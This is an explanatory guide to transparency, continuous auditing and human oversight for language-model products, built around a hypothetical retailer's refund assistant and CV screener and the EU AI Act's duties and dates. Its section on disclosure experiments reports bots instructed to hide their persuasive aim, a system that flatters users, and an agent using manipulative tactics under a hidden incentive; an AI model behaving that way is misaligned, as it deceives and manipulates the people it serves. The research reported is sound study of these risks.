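# Transparency, continuous auditing and human oversight when deploying language models

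## The three practices and who is responsible for them

Transparency, continuous auditing and human oversight are practices an organisation uses to keep control of a language model after putting it into a product. Transparency means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can and cannot do, and how well it performs. Continuous auditing means testing the running system against stated criteria, constantly or at short intervals, and keeping evidence that someone else can check. Human oversight means that people have the information, time and authority to correct the system's decisions or switch it off.

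A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. On its own a model only produces text, so a product needs other parts around it. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the product's software places before every conversation. Retrieval software finds relevant passages in documents, such as a returns policy, and adds them to the model's input. Tools are functions the model can trigger, such as looking up an order or sending a payment. Filters are separate programs that block or flag certain inputs and outputs. Any of these parts can cause a wrong answer to a customer, and the company that trained the model may have had nothing to do with most of them.

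A hypothetical online retailer has a customer-service assistant, built on another company's model, that handles 50,000 conversations a month and can issue refunds. The retailer also uses a model to screen job applications, comparing each CV with the job description and giving recruiters a score. EU law lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the screening model brings duties that the customer-service assistant does not.

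The model supplier trains the underlying model and offers it for others to use. The deploying team, here the retailer's own staff, writes the system prompt, connects the tools and runs the product. The user is whoever works with the system directly, and the affected person is whoever lives with the result. A customer who asks for a refund is both. With the screener, the recruiter is the user and the applicant is the affected person. The applicant may never see the software, so a notice on the recruiter's screen won't inform them. EU law divides the roles differently, into providers and deployers, and the retailer may be both.

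Businesses remain responsible for models they buy from other companies. In the UK, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), holds a business responsible for an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering) just as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

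### Auditing, monitoring and testing before release

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process in which an auditor obtains evidence about what an organisation or system does, evaluates it and reports the result to the people concerned. Monitoring is less demanding. The retailer monitors its assistant with a dashboard that shows refunds per hour, reply times and the share of customers who ask for a person. To audit the assistant, the retailer first needs a requirement that each output can pass or fail, for example that the assistant never rejects a return made within the extended returns period. The retailer then draws a sample of real conversations, grades each one, and files the sample with the grades so that a second person could repeat the grading. A jump on the dashboard may well prompt an audit,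 but a steady chart is weak evidence that the assistant is working correctly, because an assistant that wrongly rejects 3% of valid returns every week also produces a steady chart.

Testing before release applies the same kind of criterion before any customer uses the system. The CMA expects businesses to do it, and it catches many faults, but it can't cover everything customers might type. Suppose the retailer tries out 1,000 conversations before launch, and the assistant has a fault that shows up once in 2,000. The chance that the test misses the fault is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. In use, the same fault would affect about 25 customers a month. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, and staff tend to write tests for problems they have already thought of.

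The system also changes after the test. A supplier may alter the model behind an unchanged product name. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, point out that choosing a base model commits a project to upstream dependencies that can shift over time. A colleague may also edit the returns page that the assistant retrieves, which changes the answers even though the model stays the same. Mökander and colleagues argue for continuous auditing partly because models can keep learning in use. This reason applies poorly to the retailer because, as they acknowledge, a model with fixed parameters does not learn from new inputs. For most deploying teams, the changes to worry about are those that people make, either at the supplier or in their own organisation.

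Launch tests don't cover uses that nobody planned. For example, customers may ask a refund assistant whether a recalled heater is safe to keep using, or the marketing department may connect the assistant to a messaging app in a new country.

Repeating the tests once or twice a year helps only a little. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a page from a German research institute, gives six to twelve months as the typical interval between audits. For the retailer, that is 300,000 to 600,000 conversations. There is less agreement on how to monitor the system between audits than on the need to do so. The US standards agency NIST (2026) surveyed the monitoring of AI systems after deployment, using three workshops and a literature review. Its report mostly lists gaps, barriers and open questions, with repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

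### From telephone bills to language models

Accountants faced this problem decades earlier, when companies moved their transactions into computer systems that ran all day and left no paper to inspect. Groomer and Murthy introduced the idea of continuous auditing in 1989. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) described the Continuous Process Auditing System, which AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the company's internal auditors.

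Vasarhelyi (1996) explains in *CPAS/CCM experiences* how it worked, using billing as the example. The software copied the billing system's regular management reports to a separate workstation and extracted a few figures: the number of bills due to go out, the number the system had held back because of serious data errors, and the total dollars billed. It compared each figure with a standard and checked that the figures agreed with one another. Dollars billed, for instance, should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed the data checks, plus or minus the change in invoices held over. A deviation set off one of four grades of alarm, ranging from faults in the auditing software itself to a crisis that had to be reported to top management. Auditors could repeat daily a test that they would normally have run once a year, and look only at the exceptions.

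The prototype ran on two very large financial systems. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to say how big a deviation should trigger an alarm, and would have to learn this by running such a system. The difficulty remains, and the retailer faces it on the day it launches its assistant.

Vasarhelyi also held that ordinary auditing falls short of monitoring because it takes place after the event. Monitoring, in that account, requires constant measurement, a standard to measure against, and a chance for managers to intervene close to the event. Continuous auditing removes most of this difference, which is why people confuse it with monitoring. Like ordinary auditing, it still requires an explicit criterion and evidence on file.

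Some of the methods used for continuous auditing in accounting carry over directly. For example, refunds paid should equal refunds the assistant approved, minus failed payments and adjusted for those still in progress. But these totals can match even when the assistant refunds the wrong people and misinforms the rest. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) explain that continuous auditing in accounting follows purchase orders and invoices, while an audit of an AI system compares its behaviour with norms, which somebody has to turn into tests. They define continuous auditing of AI as a (nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors that automatically and continually checks an AI system against the relevant norms and standards. Few tools for this existed in 2022. Of the 38 published frameworks and tools they scored on six criteria,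 such as automation and regular repetition, only eight met five or more according to their table of results, or seven according to their text.

Automating an audit also creates a problem that Minkkinen and colleagues describe as a possible infinite regress, because the system that audits the AI needs auditing too. They advise keeping the auditing system simple and transparent, as the refund equation is. A judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's answers, does not meet that standard, so a team that uses one has to check its grades against a person's.

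ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has since filled part of the gap with a specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Under it, an organisation first lists the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to a system. Staff turn that list into metrics with thresholds that software can read. Software then repeatedly gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. If the status changes, staff make a correction, and the next round of measurement shows whether it worked. In *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, Fraunhofer FOKUS, which helped write the specification, calls it the first of its kind. ETSI states that the EU's AI Act does not itself require this method.

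### Three layers of audit

No single audit covers everything that can go wrong with a product like the retailer's, because the causes lie in different companies. Mökander and colleagues therefore divide auditing into three layers, each of which examines something different and requires different access.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
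| Governance audit | The supplier's organisation: quality management, risk procedures, who answers for what | Staff, internal documents, training data | Ask the supplier for results |
| Model audit | The model before anyone adapts it: performance, robustness, truthfulness, leakage of training data | The model's parameters and training datasets | Read the supplier's reports and run limited tests of its own |
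| Application audit | The finished product and its effects on people | Inputs, outputs and public documentation | Carry it out itself |

An application audit does not require access to the model's internals. The auditor first checks whether the use is lawful and whether the supplier intended the model for it. If the supplier's terms rule out automated hiring decisions, the retailer's screener fails this check, however accurate its scores are. The auditor then examines how the outputs affect different groups of people, regardless of the stated purpose, before and after launch. For the screener, the auditor could compare the scores of men and women with similar CVs.

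Results from each layer should inform the others. If the supplier's model audit shows weak performance in Finnish, the retailer should sample its Finnish conversations more heavily. The retailer should also send its log of failures to the supplier. Mökander and colleagues considered adding a governance audit of the companies that build on models, but decided against it because these companies are so numerous and scattered that the audit would be hard to implement. A retailer can still check for itself who approves what.

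Researchers disagree about whether a deploying team should audit itself. Mökander and colleagues want independent outsiders at every layer because internal auditors may collude with colleagues and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. Minkkinen and colleagues think continuous auditing suits internal audit departments best, at least for now, because it needs constant access to the system. Both points are sound, but they apply to different tasks. An outside firm is unlikely to grade the retailer's conversations every day, but it can examine the criteria, samples and grades a few times a year. In the meantime, the retailer can ensure that whoever grades the assistant does not report to the manager whose bonus depends on it. ETSI's specification allows self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification.

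### In, on and over the loop

The loop in these phrases is the cycle in which a system takes in a case, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each case before the system acts. For example, an employee might have to approve every refund above £200. A person on the loop watches the system and can step in, like a supervisor who monitors the live queue and halts payments when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the rules and reviews overall results, like a manager who chose the £200 limit and checks each month which refunds went through without approval.

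People use "human in the loop" loosely, so it helps to ask what they mean by it. The CMA tells businesses to make sure there is "a human in the loop", but in its refund example someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews exchanges with customers, and nobody approves each refund. Under stricter definitions, that reviewer is on the loop or over it.

Most high-volume products move in that direction because checking every conversation would take too much time. If an employee needed three minutes per conversation, checking 50,000 a month would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time jobs. The screener handles fewer cases with more at stake, so a recruiter could plausibly read every application that it scores low. Whether the recruiter would catch the screener's mistakes has to be tested, because people approve wrong machine output more often than one would hope.

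### How the practices depend on one another

Suppose a customer complains in May that the assistant refused a valid return in March. To judge the complaint, the retailer needs to know which model version was running, what the system prompt contained that day and which text of the returns policy the software retrieved. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which an imaginary bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. They write that in many current deployments the necessary details are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. They propose an audit trail, a time-ordered and tamper-evident record that links technical changes to the names of the people who approved them. Without something like it, the retailer cannot audit the assistant as it was in March or tell whether a fault began with the supplier's update or its own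 edit.

Human oversight in turn depends on the audit. A supervisor who has 50,000 conversations to watch and doesn't know where the errors cluster will look at whichever come up first. If last week's audit found that most wrong refusals involved gifts bought by someone else, the supervisor knows to focus on gift returns, and the manager over the loop has a reason to send them to a person.

Disclosure comes last in this chain because it makes claims that the other two practices have to support. If a retailer tells customers that its assistant applies the returns policy correctly and that staff check its decisions, it needs audit results for the first claim and review records for the second. The CMA warns businesses against overstating what an AI service can do, so an unsupported reassurance may be worse than saying nothing. Disclosure also helps with auditing, because customers who know that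 software turned them down, and who can see how to reach a person, send in complaints that show the retailer which criteria it forgot to write.

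## Working out which rules apply to a deployment

To find out which rules apply to a product, a team establishes, in order, its own legal role, what the system is for, where the affected people are, and which rules have started to apply. It then lists each resulting duty next to the record that would prove the team had met it. Most of this work concerns the EU's AI Act. The Act's text changed in July 2026, so older summaries give wrong dates. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows every addition and deletion.

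### Provider, deployer or both

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authority means deciding what the system is for and how to use it, and a company can have that authority without any technical control. One of the Commission's examples of a provider is a company that develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name.

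The retailer's assistant fits that example, because the retailer built it around another company's model and put its own name on the result. The retailer also uses the assistant, so it is both provider and deployer. The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with AI falls on the provider, so the retailer can't assume that the model supplier has taken care of it. In most cases, the supplier must give companies building on its model documentation that lets them understand what the model can and cannot do. If the supplier doesn't provide it, the retailer can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model suppliers.

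If a retailer instead buys a finished chatbot, the European Commission treats the vendor as the provider if customers can use the product "without the need for modifications or additional components". If the retailer retrains a bought system on new data and runs it under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. Many products fall between these two cases, such as a vendor's platform onto which the retailer loads its own policies, instructions and logo. The safest course then is to display the notice anyway, since it takes only one sentence on a screen, and to name the provider in the contract. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

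Outsourcing does not change who the deployer is. A retailer that pays a call centre to run the assistant on its behalf and under its control is still the deployer.

### What the system is for

The team first checks the Act's list of banned practices, which includes inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It then checks the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which do not include customer service. The assistant would become high-risk if the retailer let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because Annex III covers assessing a person's creditworthiness.

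The screener is already on the list, which includes systems meant to analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk because, for instance, they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider that relies on an exception must document why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

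The last of those points rules out the screener, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as performance at work. Scoring how well an applicant suits a job almost certainly meets that definition.

Having a recruiter make the final decision probably doesn't keep a tool out of the high-risk category either. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk uses in 2026, and law firms read the threshold in them slightly differently. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that tools which score or rank candidates are high-risk when the scores are the primary input to the decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, describes a lower threshold, under which a tool may be high-risk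 if it materially influences the decision. A retailer whose recruiters read every application might argue that the score is not their primary input, but the tool would still be high-risk under the rule on profiling.

### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

A company that only uses a system can take on the provider's duties later. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. It also happens if the company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the retailer had bought its screener, adjusting a setting described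 in the vendor's instructions would not make it the provider, but retraining the screener on its own past hiring decisions probably would, because the vendor never assessed the resulting system.

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by giving a new purpose to a system that was not high-risk. This is the easiest way to become a provider by accident. For example, a recruiter with 200 CVs to read might paste them into the company's general office assistant and ask for a ranking. If the company lets this become normal practice, it has arguably changed the assistant's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

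The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It normally has to give its successor technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If a supplier's terms rule out use in hiring, the retailer may therefore have a provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them. A register of every AI tool in the company, with its permitted purposes and a named owner, is an inexpensive safeguard, provided that somebody checks it against how staff use the tools.

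### Where the affected people are

The AI Act applies to providers that put a system into service in the EU, wherever they are based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Suppose the retailer has its head office in the UK, sells to customers in the UK and the EU, and hires staff for a warehouse in the Netherlands. The Act then covers the assistant's conversations with Finnish customers and the screener's scores for Dutch jobs, but not a conversation with a customer in Leeds. The UK has no equivalent statute, but the retailer must still comply with consumer, data protection and equality law there.

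In the United States, most of the relevant rules come from the states. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from deceiving people online about a bot's artificial identity to encourage a sale. Companies can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The state's employment regulations have explicitly applied discrimination law to automated hiring tools since October 2025, and they require employers to keep related records for four years. From January 2027, its privacy regulations also require larger businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring.

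Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions that is due to start on 1 January 2027. A team hiring in Colorado should therefore check the text in force before relying on any summary. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A team should assume a state law still applies unless its lawyers can identify the act of Congress or the court ruling that displaced it.

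South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI, and it places further duties on high-impact uses, which include hiring. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. The file's metadata must contain a hidden label, and in many cases the content must also carry one that people can see or hear. A notice written for EU customers may therefore not meet China's rules, so the retailer should repeat this step each time it opens in a new country.

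### Which rules have started to apply

The high-risk rules should have applied from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July and produced this calendar:

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans; the duty on staff AI literacy | Covers both systems |
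| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, on transparency | The assistant needs a notice |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026; new bans on AI-generated sexual material | No more time to fix an older assistant |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III | Covers the screener |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | None, unless it makes such products |

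The four-month extension for marking did not cover the other transparency duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites lawyers who point out that deployers' duties, such as labelling deepfakes, applied in full from 2 August.

The literacy duty is also weaker than it was. The original Act required companies to ensure, as best they could, that staff knew enough about AI. The amended Act requires them to take measures that help staff develop this knowledge, but explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises companies to keep records of the measures they take.

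One transitional rule could matter more to the retailer than any date in the table. If a high-risk system is in service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A screener that is already running could stay exempt for years, but it would be risky for the retailer to count on this. The Act defines "substantial modification" but not a significant change in design, and a team that replaces the underlying model every few months will struggle to argue that the design has stayed the same.

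### Was the delay justified?

The European Parliament and Council say the delay was needed because the technical standards on how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs sharply without good reason. A provider that had built its compliance file in early 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require and might have had to redo it.

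Opponents answered that the delay leaves people without protection from systems already in use. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions campaigned against the wider package of digital reforms. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, including transparency. The transitional rule strengthens the opponents' case, since a company that installs a screener during the delay may remain exempt afterwards.

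The argument about standards is convincing for providers' duties, such as testing a system for accuracy against defined measures, but much weaker for deployers' duties. An employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software is scoring them or to keep logs for six months. Lawmakers could have delayed only the providers' duties. Because they delayed both, an employer that wants to treat applicants fairly before December 2027 will have to take on some of the deployers' duties voluntarily. White & Case warns that the extension doesn't materially reduce the work required.

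### Fines and enforcement

The Act sets maximum fines as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for a banned practice and €15 million or 3% for breaching Article 50 or the main duties on high-risk systems. For giving an authority misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1%. A retailer with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €30 million for a missing chatbot notice. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €20 million could face at most €600,000 for the same breach. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching the literacy duty, although member states may create their own penalties.

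National authorities enforce Article 50 against a company like the retailer. The AI Office takes over only in certain cases, mainly when the same corporate group supplies both the model and the product, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Many countries were slow to prepare, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. As of early December 2026, no fine under Article 50 appears to have been published, so nobody can yet say how strictly authorities will interpret it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported on 2 December that the grace period for marking had ended and that non-compliance could now lead to fines.

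The Commission also gained powers over model suppliers on 2 August. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate suppliers' models, restrict access to the market and fine suppliers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The retailer would not have to pay these fines. But if the Commission restricted the model behind the assistant, the retailer might have to replace it at short notice, which is a good reason to have tested a second supplier.

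### Ordinary liability: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can comply with every AI law and still owe a customer money because its chatbot gave a wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to a page where the airline stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

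Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims, and won in February 2024. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

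The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, even in Canada, but this one relied on ordinary principles of negligence that are familiar in many countries. Its reasoning fits the retailer closely, so a link to the returns policy would not necessarily excuse a wrong answer about returns. Air Canada lost partly because it had not shown that it took reasonable care. A retailer that samples its conversations and corrects the errors it finds can use its audit records as evidence of such care. The records can also count against a company that found a fault and did not fix it.

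### Voluntary frameworks

Teams often list two voluntary frameworks alongside these laws. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework organises AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST issues no certificate for following it. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. A contract can make either binding, for instance if a large customer insists on certification.

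Both help a team organise its evidence, but neither proves that a product complies with the AI Act. Under the Act, a company is presumed to comply only if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that the retailer has a process for managing AI, but not that the notice appears in the Finnish version of the chat window.

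The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling AI content is also voluntary, but regulators give it more weight. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* calls it the only EU-wide framework that the Commission has endorsed for demonstrating compliance with those duties, and suggests that companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny. The first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, according to 高. However, signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies.

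### The two cases worked through

The retailer built the screener itself on a general-purpose model, so it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer for each system.

| System | Duty | Applies from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Support staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | Training materials and attendance records |
| Both | Avoid banned practices | 2 February 2025; additions on 2 December 2026 | Signed statement of purpose, reviewed when features change |
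| Assistant | Tell customers they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Dated screenshots from every channel and language |
| Assistant | Mark generated text, unless an exception applies | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if already on the market | Detection test results, or written reasons for relying on an exception |
| Assistant | Take reasonable care that answers are accurate | Already applies under ordinary law | Graded samples, corrections and refunds to misled customers |
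| Screener | Comply with data protection and discrimination law | Already applies | Data protection impact assessment; comparison of scores between groups |
| Screener | Explain decisions to rejected applicants who ask | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 | Copies of explanations sent |
| Screener, as provider | Manage risks, document and test the system, assess conformity, register it | 2 December 2027 | Technical file, signed declaration, database entry |
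| Screener, as deployer | Assign trained reviewers who have authority to overrule it | 2 December 2027 | Names, training records and overruled scores |
| Screener, as deployer | Keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 | Retention settings and a log retrieved as a test |
| Screener, as deployer | Tell applicants about the system | 2 December 2027 | Text of the notice and the date each applicant received it |
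| Screener, in both roles | Report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 | Written procedure, contact list and incident reports |

It is unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. Article 86, which grants it, is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so it began to apply in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those does not apply until December 2027. The retailer would do better to answer requests now than to argue with a rejected applicant about the date, especially as data protection law may already entitle that person to an explanation.

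Two duties that often appear on such lists do not apply here. The first is a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A retailer screening job applicants is none of these. The second is an outside conformity assessment. The retailer can assess the screener's conformity itself. It should record both conclusions and the reasons for them, because an inspector may ask why the documents don't exist.

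If the retailer had bought the screener and used it as instructed, the vendor would have the provider's duties. The retailer would then keep on file the vendor's instructions for use, the vendor's declaration of conformity, and proof that recruiters follow the instructions. The retailer needs to review the list whenever one of the four facts changes, even if the only change is that a recruiter in the Dutch warehouse starts using the screener's scores to decide promotions.

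## Telling people they are dealing with AI and marking what it writes

A product that talks to customers needs a notice at the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI. The text it produces may also need a machine-readable mark, and text the company publishes may need a visible label. All three duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 explain them with examples. Job applicants need a different notice under the Act's high-risk rules.

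### The notice at the start of a conversation

The provider has to build the notice into the system so that each person sees or hears it no later than the first interaction, and again whenever they start a new session. The wording must make clear that the other party is not human, as in the Commission's example, "You are interacting with an AI system." The Commission recommends putting the notice close to the text box and, where the risk justifies it, keeping a label on screen throughout. On the telephone, the system has to speak the notice, because a tone alone is not enough.

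Several common forms of disclosure fail if a company relies on them alone. Few customers read terms and conditions, so a clause there does not count as disclosure. The word "assistant" alone is ambiguous because it can also mean a person. A banner reading "Services on this website use AI" doesn't identify which conversations are with software, and "this system uses LLMs" names a technology without explaining what that means for customers. An invisible watermark can't serve as the notice either.

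The Act waives the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It requires that there be "almost no doubt left", and a provider cannot use the exception for a system open to the general public, which includes children and people who know little about AI. A coding tool available only to professional developers qualifies. The Commission lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that do not, so the retailer needs a notice even if its assistant has a cartoon robot as its profile picture.

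The retailer doesn't need the notice when an employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it as the customer's main contact. It still needs the notice if the software sends its own replies and an employee has ten seconds to stop each one, because being able to stop a reply is not the same as reviewing it. If a chat switches between software and staff, the customer must be able to tell which replies came from the software.

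One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, complaints handling, AI companions and services for vulnerable people. A dispute over a refund is a complaint, so the retailer should repeat the notice when the assistant refuses a refund. The assistant must also disclose that it is AI whenever a customer asks or seems to think it is human.

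An agent that contacts other people must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. The retailer's assistant might email a courier's depot about a lost parcel, and the retailer can't know whether a person or another program will read the message. The Commission's solution is to design the agent to identify itself whenever a person is reasonably likely to read its message. It should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when that person authorises a payment.

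The retailer could place this notice directly above the text box:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. It can check your order and issue refunds, and it sometimes makes mistakes. You can type "staff" at any time to reach a person.

Only the first sentence is there to satisfy Article 50. The others help the customer, and the retailer should include the last one only if typing the word brings a person into the chat. An "AI" badge stays beside the company's name throughout the chat. When the assistant refuses a refund, it adds: "An AI system made this decision. Type 'staff' to have a person check it." Its emails to the courier open with "This message is from an AI agent acting for" and the retailer's name. The retailer needs these texts in every language it sells in, and screen readers must be able to read the badge aloud wherever EU accessibility law covers the shop.

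### Whether the notice changes what people do

The notice is supposed to help people judge how far to trust the system, but it had almost no effect in the most direct test so far. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. It ran in the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect. A third of the participants saw no label, a third saw a card and a permanent banner with the EU's "AI-generated" label, and the rest saw the same label plus the bot's instructions, including what it would argue for and that it should hide its aim.

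| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But it gave them little new information, because 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosing the bot's purpose roughly halved its influence. Participants who were told the purpose also found the methods of the campaign behind the bot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

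*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 2,610 people and a system that flattered its users. Simply telling people that the system was an AI did not significantly change how they saw it. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered their trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on whether they followed its advice. A general warning may work better against political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warning people before they talked with a persuasive model helped protect them, in experiments that assigned the warning at random.

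Companies often worry that disclosure will reduce trust or sales, and some evidence supports them. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an older experiment by Luo and colleagues in which disclosing that a seller was AI cut purchases by more than 79%. That experiment used telephone sales calls, where customers may well have thought the voice was a person's. This could explain why the result differs from the UK study, in which nearly everyone had already guessed they were dealing with AI. If so, a notice matters most on the telephone, and a retailer's results from text chat may not apply to a voice line.

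Trust also falls when people find out that a system has been working against them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who saw the disclosures rated the agent's intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 among those who did not. But trust in AI in general fell in both groups by the end, after the researchers told everyone about the agent's real incentive, so hiding the manipulation had only delayed the loss of trust.

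These results suggest that the retailer should disclose more than Article 50 requires. If the retailer's system prompt has the assistant offer store credit before a cash refund, the notice could read, "It will offer store credit first. You can ask for your money back instead." Most of the evidence comes from political persuasion, so it is unclear how much such a notice would affect shoppers, but it would at least give them information they don't already have.

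The experiments do not show how quickly people stop noticing a disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a single conversation and warn that the effect may weaken with repetition. The Commission cites the same risk, "banner blindness", as a reason to keep notices proportionate. The retailer can check for it by asking a small random sample of customers after the chat whether they had been dealing with a person or software, and comparing the answers of first-time and regular users. If regular users are wrong more often, moving the reminder to the moment of a refusal will probably help more than making the banner bigger.

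### Which outputs need a machine-readable mark

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers must separately make detection possible, so one that marks its text but gives nobody the means to find the mark has not complied.

The guidelines exempt source code, single words and captions, and messages that pass only between machines from marking. They also exempt standard editing, such as correcting grammar, and count translation as a minor alteration. Summaries and substantial rewriting need a mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) does not require signatories to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 English words. This threshold may fall as methods improve.

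| The retailer's output | Mark needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-word chat reply | No, under the Code | Shorter than 200 tokens |
| A 300-word email to a customer | Yes, a watermark | Longer than 200 tokens |
| A long letter as a PDF | Yes, a watermark and signed metadata | The file format can carry metadata |
| A refund instruction to the payment system | No | Only machines read it |
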